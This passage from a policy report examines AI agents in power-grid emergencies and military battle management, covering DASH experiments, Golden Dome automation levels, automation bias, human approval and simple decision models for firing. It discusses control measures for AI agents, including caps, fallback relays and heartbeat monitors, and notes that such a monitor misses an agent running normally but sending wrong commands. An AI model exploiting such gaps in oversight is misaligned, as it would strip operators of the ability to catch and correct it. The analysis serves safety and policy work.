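The simulations are a weak basis for predicting how a real grid would behave. The model leaves out line overloads and cascading failures, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier study it is based on. The paper is inconsistent about whether its best case had three or six AI operators of each kind. Most importantly, the "AI" in the crucial test is an operator with more options and the usual tendency to sometimes choose badly. Real software might choose better. But the argument for limiting how far any one operator can move in a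 single step does not depend on those details. In the model, that limit prevented both the worst and the best outcomes.

### Manual control and the loss of an AI system

The American electricity sector has no widespread regulation of AI, and Stewart and colleagues expect standards to lag behind its adoption. They recommend matching safeguards to the harm a mistake could do. Software that writes customers' energy reports can run largely by itself, but an AI that operates protective equipment may need a conventional fallback and conditions for manual control. They also note that small utilities often buy AI as part of other products and lack the freedom to try several or the bargaining power to have one changed. At those utilities, a vendor may in effect decide how much authority the software has.

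PNNL's advice on control-room automation predates current language models but applies to them too. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) recommends that a tool be accurate, be available around the clock and let operators take manual control if it malfunctions. Tools that assess risk should also show operators which factors they use and how they combine them.

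Operators need practice to take over from an AI. NERC's training standard, PER-005, requires companies to list the real-time tasks that reliability depends on and to confirm that their staff can perform each one. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that some of these tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a whole career. If AI also takes over the routine work, operators will have even less experience, which is the problem Hawley found among Patriot crews. Exercises with the AI switched off would show whether a control room can still manage without it.

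Manual control is a sensible fallback for an adviser that fails during an emergency like the one in Texas in 2021, when operators had minutes to act. It would have been too slow for the Iberian cascade, which took about half a minute from the first disconnection to the complete blackout. A controller that acts that fast needs an automatic fallback. In the Texas experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the ordinary relays as a backup with a longer delay, and included them in the simulator so that the agent learned to work with them. If the agent stops, the relays still shed load, but later than they would today. A monitor like the "heartbeat" that NERC suggests for alarm software could restore the relays' normal delay as soon as the agent stops. The monitor would not detect an agent that was running normally but sending the wrong commands.

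### Letting AI act within set limits

The case for letting AI act is that operators may not have time to. In 2019 Huang and colleagues cited the 2011 blackout in the American Southwest, which unfolded in 11 minutes and left operators too little time to understand it and respond. In faster emergencies, the realistic alternative to an AI agent is a relay, which also acts without human approval and can also be wrong. An agent with hundreds of measurements can judge whether cutting load elsewhere would work better, which a relay that measures one voltage cannot do. This is a good reason to compare the agent with the relay it would replace rather than with an ideal operator who has time to think.

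Critics reply that AI is least prepared for the events in which it would matter most. RAND warns of erratic decisions in natural disasters and other emergencies that are poorly represented in the training data. Supporters can answer that engineers can simulate as many rare disasters as they like, but this only works for disasters that somebody has thought of. Each scenario in the Texas experiment had a single short circuit, and the operating conditions came from two summer months. None resembled a February freeze in which load shedding cut off the gas supply, a case engineers can add now because it has happened.

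A good service record would not be enough to show that an agent is reliable, because serious emergencies are rare. To establish with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 emergency in 1,000, the agent would have to handle about 3,000 in a row without a failure. At five serious voltage emergencies a year, that would take 600 years. Mathematical guarantees are also hard to obtain. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (2020) acknowledges that reinforcement learning usually cannot guarantee the safety of the system it controls. It proposes adding safety constraints to the training, but demonstrates them only in simulations of a 39-node grid.

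An external limit on how much load the agent can cut can make its reliability less critical. Suppose that the relays would cut 1,750 MW in each emergency and the agent reduces this by 450 MW, but that it occasionally malfunctions and blacks out a 50,000 MW grid. If the outages last equally long, one malfunction in about 110 emergencies cancels the whole benefit. If a separate device prevents the agent from cutting more than 5,000 MW, it takes a malfunction in about one emergency in eight to cancel the benefit. Such a cap is worth having even for a well-tested agent. In the Texas design, five successive cuts of 20% could in principle disconnect all the load at the chosen places in half a second, unless the filter or another limit stopped them.

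The cap would not help if the agent cut too little load, so the relays have to remain as a backup. It also would not help if load shedding were the wrong response. For that case, engineers could require a separate voltage relay to confirm low voltage before any of the agent's cuts take effect. In Spain, this check would have blocked an agent from shedding load if it had mistaken high voltage for the kind of emergency it was designed to handle. But a faulty relay could block a cut that the grid needed, so engineers would have to decide in advance whether they would rather risk blocking a necessary cut or allowing a wrong one.

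## AI in air battle management and missile defence

A grid operator can reconnect customers if an AI agent sheds too much load, but most missiles cannot be recalled after launch. In the US Air Force's recent experiments, AI has only advised the officers who direct an air battle. The leaders of Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, also want the option of letting software run the whole response when an attack moves too fast for people.

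### From detection to firing

Sensor fusion combines reports from radars, satellites and other sensors into one track for each object. Suppose two radars each report one aircraft, the reported positions are 2 km apart, and each radar is typically wrong by about 1 km. Two reports of the same aircraft would then typically differ by about 1.4 km (the square root of 1² + 1²), so a 2 km gap is not unusual for a single aircraft, and the software would probably merge the reports. If the radars had actually detected a friendly fighter and the drone it was chasing, the merged track could combine the fighter's position with the drone's identity.

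Classification software then gives the track an identity, often with a confidence score. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik imagines a naval officer whose screen shows a hostile fast boat with 94% confidence. The officer has time to read the score but not to ask what it is based on. If developers trained the software on examples in which half the boats were hostile, a score of 94% means that the evidence is about 16 times as likely to come from a hostile boat as from a harmless one. In waters where only 1 boat in 50 is hostile, the chance that this boat is hostile is then 24%. Developers can correct the score for local conditions if somebody supplies the local share of hostile boats.

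Matching weapons to targets is the job that suits computers best. Suppose two interceptors face two incoming missiles, with these chances of a hit:

| | Missile 1 | Missile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor A | 90% | 80% |
| Interceptor B | 80% | 30% |

An officer in a hurry might take the best single shot and send interceptor A at missile 1. That leaves interceptor B with a poor shot at missile 2, and together they destroy an average of 1.2 missiles. Sending A at missile 2 and B at missile 1 destroys an average of 1.6. Ten interceptors and ten missiles can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways, and software can find the best pairing in a fraction of a second. But that pairing is the best only if the estimated chances of destroying each missile are right and somebody has entered which missiles would do more harm.

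The most complex job for AI is proposing courses of action, which are complete plans for a strike or a defence. A bomber might reach its target by several routes, each with different risks and needs for tankers, jammers and reconnaissance. Software can work out many plans and leave the choice to a commander.

Before automating its air-defence terminals, the US Army planned to list everything human operators do at them and then identify the data behind each task, according to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). This order is sensible because operators may do useful things that no manual mentions, such as remembering that a particular aircraft took off with a faulty transponder.

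### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Software companies and a military coding team build tools alongside the battle managers who will use them, then test the tools in a simulated conflict.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how the Air Force measured the new software's effect in the opening round. American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the software. For each target, they had to decide which actions were possible, permissible and desirable. With the software, they decided seven times faster on average. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". The same people did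 both scenarios, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed, but it is unlikely to explain all of a sevenfold increase.

| Experiment | Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what can be done about each target | Baseline | Seven times faster, errors at about the human rate |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, not all usable |
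| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build complete courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% usable | Under a minute, 97% usable with the best tools |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in the same time, by one officer's account |

Accounts of DASH 2 differ on how good the software's plans were. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software was as accurate as people. It acknowledged that one tool's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time, but claimed that a single adjustment would have raised the figure above 90%. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the mistakes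 were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Claude blamed the two-week deadline and expected later versions to do better.

Both accounts can be true, because hurried people also produce bad plans. But even when two sets of plans have the same error rate, the errors in one can be harder to catch. An officer will immediately spot a tank assigned to an air mission, but will need expertise and some time to notice that the forecast cloud will block a sensor.

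The volume of output also makes checking harder. Two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If a crew spent 30 seconds on each solution, it would need more than 50 hours to check one company's output. In practice, a crew will look only at the few plans the software ranks highest, so the ranking filters out most of the options before any officer sees them.

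The results of DASH 3 were much better, and Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted them with the subtle errors of earlier tests. According to DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, the Air Force worked with British and Canadian operators and observed no hallucinations. But the headline comparison is between the best software and typical human performance. The average across all seven teams' tools and the score of the best human crew would be more informative. The simulation also left out weather, except for effects, such as airfield closures, that the organisers announced by hand. The 97% therefore does not show that the software had overcome the kind of mistake Claude described. One American participant called some of the plans "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from.

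In the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint, or MASH, the Air Force joined tools from different companies into one sequence. One tool identified what could be done about a target, another matched weapons to it, and a third built the plan. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes an officer whose team completed five or six taskings in the time one used to take. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that the full analysis was still under way.

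Errors accumulate along a chain of tools. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. If each is right 97% of the time, all three are right 91% of the time. An early mistake is also the hardest to see at the end, because the later tools can produce a competent plan against the wrong target.

A later DASH put a mixed crew under a Space Force officer and changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. Henley says in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the framework is meant to move proven tools onto the classified networks that crews use in war. The Air Force's account gives no figures for speed or accuracy. The most useful figure to have before the tools are moved would be how often crews reject bad recommendations, which the organisers could measure by planting some.

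### Golden Dome's command system

The Golden Dome programme, which President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025, is supposed to link satellites, radars, ships, missile batteries and eventually orbital interceptors into one defence of the United States. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, expects a first operational capability in the summer of 2028 and said that two tests of the command system had succeeded (MeriTalk, *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational*). He described the command system as a "glue layer" on top of the separate command systems that Patriot, Aegis and others already have (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027*, 2026).

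Connecting sensors and launchers changes who controls a shot. A Patriot crew now fires mainly on what its own radar detects. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who commands the task force preparing to operate Golden Dome, described an arrangement of "any sensor, best shooter" in Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*. A battery might then fire at a track that its own radar has not detected. Shared tracks would have helped the Patriot crew of 2003, which was isolated from the wider air picture, but they also mean that one false track could reach every launcher in the country.

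In Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026), Guetlein said he wants AI to combine the sensor data, pick the best weapon for each threat, help carry out the interception and assess the damage. Operators would set the degree of automation anywhere "from none to fully automated" and raise it as the fighting got faster. In September he added that in peacetime the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop".

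Others see a smaller role for people. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD wants an automated network that detects threats and responds within milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that mass attacks will require command systems that decide without human input, according to Sherman's (2025) *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*.

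An automation dial transfers the final decision from people to software, so the authority to set it is at least as important as the authority to fire. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome but ask who will decide that a threat has accelerated, which shots the system will refuse, and what happens once an enemy learns what changes the setting. An enemy might stage a feint to push the system into full automation, then exploit a weakness in its rules. Officers would also have to keep track of the setting. In 2003, a Patriot commander ordered the launchers readied, and one fired because the batteries were in automatic mode.

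### Half a minute to approve a shot from orbit

The pressure to automate is greatest for interceptors in space, which are meant to hit missiles soon after launch. A missile is bright and fairly slow while its engines burn, and it has not yet released warheads or decoys. But an intercontinental missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, and an interceptor can reach the missile in that time only from a nearby orbit.

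| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The missile's engines burn | 180 |
| Satellites detect the launch and confirm it | −30 |
| Software predicts the path and chooses an interceptor | −15 |
| The order reaches the interceptor | −5 |
| The interceptor flies 600 km at 6 km a second | −100 |
| **Left for approval** | **30** |

Thirty seconds might be enough for an officer to decide on one launch, if the officer was already at the console and had authority to approve the shot. It would not be enough to consider a hundred launches separately, or to find and brief the president, who must approve the use of today's ground-based interceptors. Those interceptors hit warheads later in flight, when there is more time. Permission to use an interceptor in orbit would have to be given in advance.

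Human approval also raises the cost of the defence. Without the 30 seconds for approval, the same interceptor could start from 780 km away instead of 600 and cover about 69% more of the earth's surface. A defence that keeps the approval step would need roughly 70% more interceptors in orbit for the same protection. Guetlein has said that space-based interceptors are physically feasible, but that he will not decide on production until companies show they are affordable. A government may drop human approval to save money on interceptors, even if a human decision is technically possible.

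In peacetime the system would be set to full human control, so in a surprise attack the missiles' engines might burn out before anyone could increase the automation. A commander who wants protection from surprise therefore has to leave some automation on all the time, even when the only rockets in the air are launching satellites. That requires narrow rules, for example that the system may fire by itself only at launches from listed missile fields and never at an announced space launch.

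Gopalaswamy and Dant offer Israel's civil-defence command as a model, because a radar detection there can trigger a public warning within seconds under rules that people wrote and rehearsed beforehand. Preparing rules this way is worth copying, but the comparison makes the problem look easier than it is, because a mistaken interception could destroy another country's rocket, possibly with a crew aboard, while a false warning sends people to a shelter for a few minutes.

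They also cite two cases in which caution caused the harm. In December 2023, drones flew over a Virginia air base on 17 consecutive nights, and nobody there had the authority to act. The following month, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. It arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor. Faster software might have distinguished between the two drones at Tower 22, but in Virginia the drones had already been detected, and the commanders needed someone with permission to respond.

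Officers using the first version of Golden Dome may not face the full difficulty of these choices. Guetlein has said that the 2028 stage will focus on an attack by a "rogue nation" or an attempt to destroy the country's leadership, with the complete system to follow by 2035. In an attack by a handful of missiles, officers could give each one far more attention than in a mass attack.

### Whether approval is a real check

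A person who approves a recommendation can stop a mistake only by noticing it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how well people do this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had 80 students handle several tasks at once in a simple flight simulator. All the students had instruments that were always correct, and half also had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and prompted them when something needed attention. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97% of those events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

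Trained officers may do better than students in a laboratory, who risk nothing. But the students had an advantage that missile crews often lack, a perfectly reliable second source on the same screen.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to air defence in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew the least about AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended most to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. An introductory course might therefore make a crew less careful, at least for a while.

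A tool's good performance can also weaken the human check on it. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, describes users who question a system less as it proves fast and consistent. Air Force participants reported trusting the tools more as DASH 3 went on. If a tool is right 97% of the time, that trust is mostly deserved, but about one recommendation in 33 will be bad, and it is hard for an officer to keep looking for errors that rare.

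Suppose a careful reviewer catches four bad plans in five and a rushed one catches one in five. These numbers of bad plans get through:

| | Careful reviewer | Rushed reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 plans, 70% valid | 6 | 24 |
| 100 plans, 97% valid | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 500 plans, 97% valid | 3 | 12 |

Better software can make up for a worse reviewer, which is the strongest argument for using it. But if commanders use the time it saves to carry out five times as many strikes, a rushed reviewer with excellent software lets through twice as many bad plans as a careful reviewer with mediocre software. The benefit depends largely on whether commanders spend the saved time checking plans or striking more targets.

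In September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a human rights commission of the US House of Representatives that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times. She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time, and said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Her testimony is evidence that people have less time to decide, but it does not show how often people in Ukraine have approved a wrong target. Measuring that would require a count of decisions and their outcomes.

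Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate focused too much on how autonomous a system is. He wanted policymakers to ask whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular setting, and whether anyone can audit its decisions. A small change in input can substantially change the output of a system that relies on statistical inference, so a good result in one exercise may not carry over to a slightly different one. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment warned against blaming AI for everything, since commanders decide how much civilian harm they will accept and software then works within that limit.

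The commission opened with a case that involved no AI. In Kirkuk in 2004, the American squad leader Nick Ellison came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic, and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had only moments, but he had independent evidence for judging whether the men were a threat. An officer who sees only the software's conclusion could have several minutes and still be less able to judge whether a threat is real.

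### The Minab strike and the missing records

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials say it killed at least 168 people, most of them children. US military investigators have said that American forces probably carried out the strike, but the Pentagon had not released their findings by the September hearing.

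Investigators have published no finding that AI helped select the school. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had, and whether the military had used the Maven Smart System, its AI-assisted targeting software. The strike is therefore evidence of a serious targeting failure, but not yet of a failure by AI or by the people approving its recommendations.

AI's role in a strike may be difficult to establish even with full access. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the commission that the military has limited means of determining whether AI contributes to strikes on civilians. The Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties is not required to mention AI, and Klasing proposed that it should be. An inspector general's review in May found that the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform.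 Before the annual report could cover AI's role, someone would have to record what the software recommended, what else the officer saw and how long the decision took.

### What the rules require

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some systems from that review, including human-supervised ones that defend a base or ship against sudden or mass attacks.

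The wording leaves commanders room to adapt, but nobody can measure compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that an officer who merely glances at a recommendation could satisfy the wording, and so could a system that fires without approval. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy pushes for speed and calls for an "AI-first" force with redesigned workflows. The redesign could build in time for review, or remove it without anyone deciding to.

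No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed one in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. They gave a group of experts until 2026 to draft the elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so a single country can hold up a text that nearly every other country supports. The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, but they are not binding. In December 2024 it passed one on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to three, with Russia among those opposed.

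A treaty that required human control would face the same problem as the American directive. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell from a weapon whether the officer operating it considers each target or presses the button out of habit. Logs of each decision might show this, but few armed forces would let foreigners read them.

### Machine authority against incoming weapons

The case for letting a machine fire by itself is strongest when the target is a projectile already in flight. Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles, destroy incoming rockets within milliseconds. A grenade fired from 60 metres away at 300 metres a second arrives in a fifth of a second, so these systems could not stop it if a person had to approve each shot. Supporters of Golden Dome extend the argument to a mass missile attack, in which people may have time to make one decision but not hundreds.

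The machine must recognise an incoming weapon before it can respond, and it can get this wrong, as the Patriot computer in Kuwait did when it mistook a Tornado aircraft for a missile.

That objection is much stronger at long range than at short range. Almost nothing except a weapon flies at a tank from 60 metres at that speed, and the defence can fire only at something about to hit the tank, although fragments from the defence may injure people nearby. A track 40 km away could be many things. Whether a system may fire without approval should therefore depend on how many harmless objects fit its firing criteria. Firing without approval may be acceptable against a ballistic missile high above the atmosphere, but not against a low, slow aircraft near an airport.

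### A minimum of five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a law requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the shot. The rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as ships and vehicles, but not defence against incoming munitions. Commanders could waive the delay when operations required it.

The figure comes mainly from studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds cannot build even a minimal understanding of the road, and their understanding keeps improving with more time, up to about seven seconds. For an upper limit, the group cites research in which position updates about ten seconds old made combat identification significantly worse.

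Neither comparison fits very well. A driver who looks up can check the car's software against the road, but an officer may have only the software's own display to look at. The research on old position data is about stale information, not time to think, and a screen can keep updating while an officer considers it. The group also cites the Tornado, saying that the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, but the British inquiry put the crew's time at about a minute. If the inquiry was right, the crew had about twelve times the proposed minimum and still fired, because they had nobody to ask.

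Critics usually object that an enemy without such a rule would shoot first. The group replies that American systems already tolerate delays from slow data links, and that commanders could use the waiver. For many targets, the delay does matter little. A boat at 40 knots covers about 100 metres in five seconds and 1.2 km in a minute, so Viteznik's imaginary officer could wait far longer. The waiver is the weaker part of the proposal, because commanders are most likely to use it during a confused and frightening attack, when crews are also most likely to mistake friendly forces for the enemy.

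A fixed minimum time for approval is still better than none, because it would stop a designer from giving officers so little time that they approve by reflex. The rule would do more good if it also gave officers separate sensor data, since five seconds is enough to notice that two displays disagree. AI in nuclear warning needs the same safeguard.

### Approval of every strike

The most cautious position is that a person should approve every strike. Claude took a version of this position after DASH 2, saying a human would have to be in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to check that plans were viable and to make the decision. People can recognise circumstances that no developer anticipated, as Ellison did in Kirkuk. Investigators can also question a named officer who approved a strike.

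Opponents answer that if a person must approve every engagement, then in a fast or very large attack approval will either come too slowly to stop the missiles or become a formality. The formality may be worse than open automation, because the officer takes the blame for a decision the software effectively made, while the designers and commanders who set up the system escape attention. Two Patriot crews and their tactical director were in much the same position in 2003.

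The reply is persuasive for missile defence, but it has little bearing on most strikes against fixed targets. A building does not move, and commanders usually choose when to attack it. If AI shortens the planning from hours to minutes, they can use some of the time saved to check that the building is still what the records show. Feldstein noted that AI can help by verifying intelligence and detecting changes in images. Such strikes should require approval from an officer who has evidence from a source other than the targeting software.

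## When one decision-maker does better than several

An officer who has to approve a strike adds a second judgement to the software's, but doing so takes time. Economists study the same trade-off in the theory of teams, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner founded. A team is a group of people who want the same result but have different information and control different decisions. Nobody in it has a reason to lie or pursue a private aim, so the theory isolates the effect of who knows what, and when. One person who decides for everybody can pool the evidence and coordinate their actions, but collecting the evidence takes time, and some local detail is lost.

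### An old picture of everything, or a fresh picture of one part

In *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026) calculate how old a wider view can get before a current but narrower one is better. In their simplest example, two sensors report signals that vary independently, and someone has to estimate the current average of the two from either one sensor's current reading or older readings from both. The single reading leaves out half of the average, but the older pair becomes less accurate as the signals drift. The single reading is better once the pair is more than 0.35T old, where T is the coherence time, roughly how long a reading remains useful for prediction. With a coherence time of one minute, that is 21 seconds.

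A complete view is worth a longer wait when the decisions depend more on each other. In a model of many agents who share a resource, the limit is

longest worthwhile delay = (T ÷ 2) × ln(1 + c)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and c is the strength of the penalty on the agents' combined use of the resource, relative to the penalty on each agent's own action. If c is zero, the agents have nothing to coordinate and any delay is too long. With a coherence time of one minute, the longest acceptable delay is 21 seconds when c is 1 and 69 seconds when c is 9. A headquarters that allocates scarce interceptors among batteries can therefore work with older data than a crew defending only itself.

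How much of a system a decision-maker should see also depends on the decision. When Moeller and Krishnamachari changed only how much each decision depended on distant conditions in a simulated ring of 64 points, the best viewing distance increased from one step to five. An operator who decides how much load a whole grid must shed needs information from a wider area than one who chooses which of its circuits to disconnect.

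In the model, actions do not change the environment, but in practice an enemy reacts and relays set each other off. The agent in the model must also give up its fresh reading to get the wider, older one. An officer who keeps the battery's own radar picture and adds an older one from headquarters should do at least as well as with the radar alone, because he can ignore the older picture. People cannot always ignore such information, however. The captain of Sides had a sound reading of his own but gave it up because he assumed that Vincennes knew more.

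Teams can also divide a decision. *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (Arrow and Radner, 1979) studies a manager who allocates resources with full information, while local managers run their processes with only local information. In a large team, giving the local managers full information too has almost no value. This supports the division of labour between ERCOT and the local companies in Texas. But the result requires the local processes to be independent of one another, which the circuits that powered gas plants were not.

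### Urgency and the number of people who must agree

Bolton and Farrell (1990), in *Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay*, found that people who act separately tend to wait for each other, duplicate each other's work, or both. Two batteries facing one missile might both fire at it, or each might leave it to the other. Bolton and Farrell conclude that deciding separately is worthwhile when there is little urgency or a great deal of private information, but is the wrong choice for urgent problems where private information matters less.

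Veetil (2017), in *Coordination in centralized and decentralized systems*, reached a similar result in a simulation where numbered agents have to line up in order. A coordinator who hears every number places everyone in one step, while agents who only swap places with their neighbours need many steps. But the coordinator is more vulnerable to errors. If agent 3 mistakenly reports that it is number 5, it takes agent 5's place, and agent 5 has to go somewhere else. MISO had this weakness in 2003, when the wrong status for one line left it without an estimate for a whole region.

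These findings are consistent with delegating engagement authority to a battery when time is short, because a battery commander who fires without asking is also a single decision-maker. Requiring several people to agree slows decisions in an emergency, whether those people are in a headquarters or in the field. Where to place the single decision-maker is a separate choice, which depends on how long messages take and who has the better evidence.

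A single controller can also be riskier without being wrong more often. If ten batteries run separate software, each with a 1% chance of a bad setting, the expected number of faulty batteries is 0.1. If all ten share one system with the same 1% chance, the expected number is still 0.1, but a bad setting makes all ten fail together. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) makes this argument about governments: other things equal, concentrating authority leaves average performance the same but makes it vary more. That variation is tolerable if ten failures at once are only ten times as bad as one, but they might be far worse for Golden Dome, where a false track could reach every launcher.

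### Hayek's man on the spot

The best-known argument against a central decision-maker is in Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek wrote that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place" and is lost when officials turn it into statistics for a planning board, so decisions that depend on it should go to "the man on the spot". He conceded that this person also has to know how his decision fits with everyone else's, but argued that he can learn this from prices. For example, a manufacturer who uses tin only has to know that tin has become more expensive, not why.

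Units in an air battle have no shared signal that coordinates their decisions the way prices do in a market. A power grid has a close equivalent in its frequency, because any generator can respond when the frequency falls without its owner knowing the cause. But a single number is enough only if it measures the actual danger. In Spain's 2025 blackout, the danger was excessive voltage, which frequency does not show.

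The main modern objection is that computers can now collect knowledge that only people on the spot used to have. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a firm with a headquarters and two local managers. If the managers cannot pass on their knowledge, the firm does better when the managers control the assets. If AI can record and copy that knowledge, central control is better whenever coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort by more than 1 + 3a, where a is the share of that return the manager could get alone. If a manager could get half the return alone, for example, coordination would have to multiply the return by more than 2.5.

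Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI may equally bring the headquarters' knowledge to local people and make them more capable. Both arguments concern firms, which have months to invest and adjust. In an emergency, AI may help a headquarters understand more, but the headquarters still has to send its order over the same link in the same few seconds.

In *Power to the Edge* (2003), the defence researchers David Alberts and Richard Hayes argued that central planners notice changes slowly and leave the people who carry out the plan badly informed. They wanted militaries to share information widely over networks, so that units at the "edge" of an organisation could coordinate among themselves.

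Brown (2005), in *Power to the Edge…Sometimes*, argues that having information is different from understanding it. His example is the few people who can tell male from female chicks at hatching but cannot explain how. He adds that a network carries data to the centre as easily as to the edge, so having a network does not justify placing command at either. Brown would let command move to whoever understands the situation and wants the best result for the whole force. That is a good principle for planning a campaign, but nobody can work out who understands best with ten seconds left, so commanders have to decide that beforehand.

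Scott (2006), in *Organizing on the Edge*, points out that a person who receives everything cannot read it all, that a chain of command determines who answers for a decision as well as who makes it, and that Alberts and Hayes ignore conflicts of interest. But such conflicts do not always favour central control. According to *When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008), self-interested managers communicate better with each other and worse with their superiors as their need to coordinate grows, so leaving decisions to them can be better even when coordination is extremely important. This probably applies more to rival power companies than to officers in one air force.

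### A decision to fire, worked through

An officer has one hostile reading on a track and has to decide whether to shoot. Let p be the chance that the track is hostile, M the cost of a mistaken shot, and L the cost of letting an attacker through. Firing carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × M, and holding fire one of p × L. The first is smaller when

p > M ÷ (M + L)

If missing an attacker is ten times as bad as firing by mistake, the officer should fire when the chance that the track is hostile is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The single reading in the report's first example left a 28% chance that the track was hostile, so the officer should fire, even though the shot will be wrong 72% of the time. The expected loss from firing is 0.72M, where M is the loss from a mistaken shot, compared with 2.8M for holding fire.

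The threshold for firing depends on M, the harm from a mistaken shot, and L, the harm from failing to stop a real attack. The people best placed to set these values are seldom at the console, and a crew under attack will naturally count its own lives heavily. If the crew might be shooting down a full airliner to stop a small drone, M might be ten times L. The threshold is then 91%, so even two independent hostile readings, which give 88%, do not justify a shot.

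The officer can also wait for a second sensor that is right 95% of the time and then fire only if it agrees. Two mistakes remain possible:

- The track is harmless and the second sensor wrongly confirms it as hostile. The chance is 0.72 × 0.05, or 3.6%, which adds 0.036M to the expected loss.
- The track is hostile and the second sensor misses it. The chance is 0.28 × 0.05, or 1.4%, which adds 0.14M because a missed attacker costs 10M.

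The expected loss falls to about 0.18M, so the second reading saves 0.54M. But a later shot may be more likely to miss. This matters only in the 26.5% of cases where the track is hostile and the second sensor confirms it, and each extra miss costs 10M. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay raises the chance of a failed intercept by more than about 20 percentage points.

| Second reading | Expected loss | Added chance of a failed intercept that cancels the gain |
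|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72M | |
| Independent of the first | 0.18M | 20% |
| Copies the first half of the time | 0.45M | 10% |
| Always copies the first | 0.72M | 0% |

A copied reading cannot stop the shot, so waiting for it only does harm. If the delay raises the chance of a miss by 5 percentage points, the harm is 0.14M.

Even an independent second reading has no value if it cannot change the decision. One hostile and one harmless reading of equal quality cancel out, which returns the chance that the track is hostile to the original 1 in 50. If L is more than 49 times M, as it might be for a nuclear warhead, that chance is still above the threshold for firing, and the officer would fire whatever the second sensor showed. With L at 100M, only a second sensor that was right more than about 97.5% of the time could stop the shot. The same figures would also justify firing at a track with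 no reading at all. A commander who gets that result should doubt the estimates of L and of the share of hostile tracks before accepting it.

### Votes and shared mistakes

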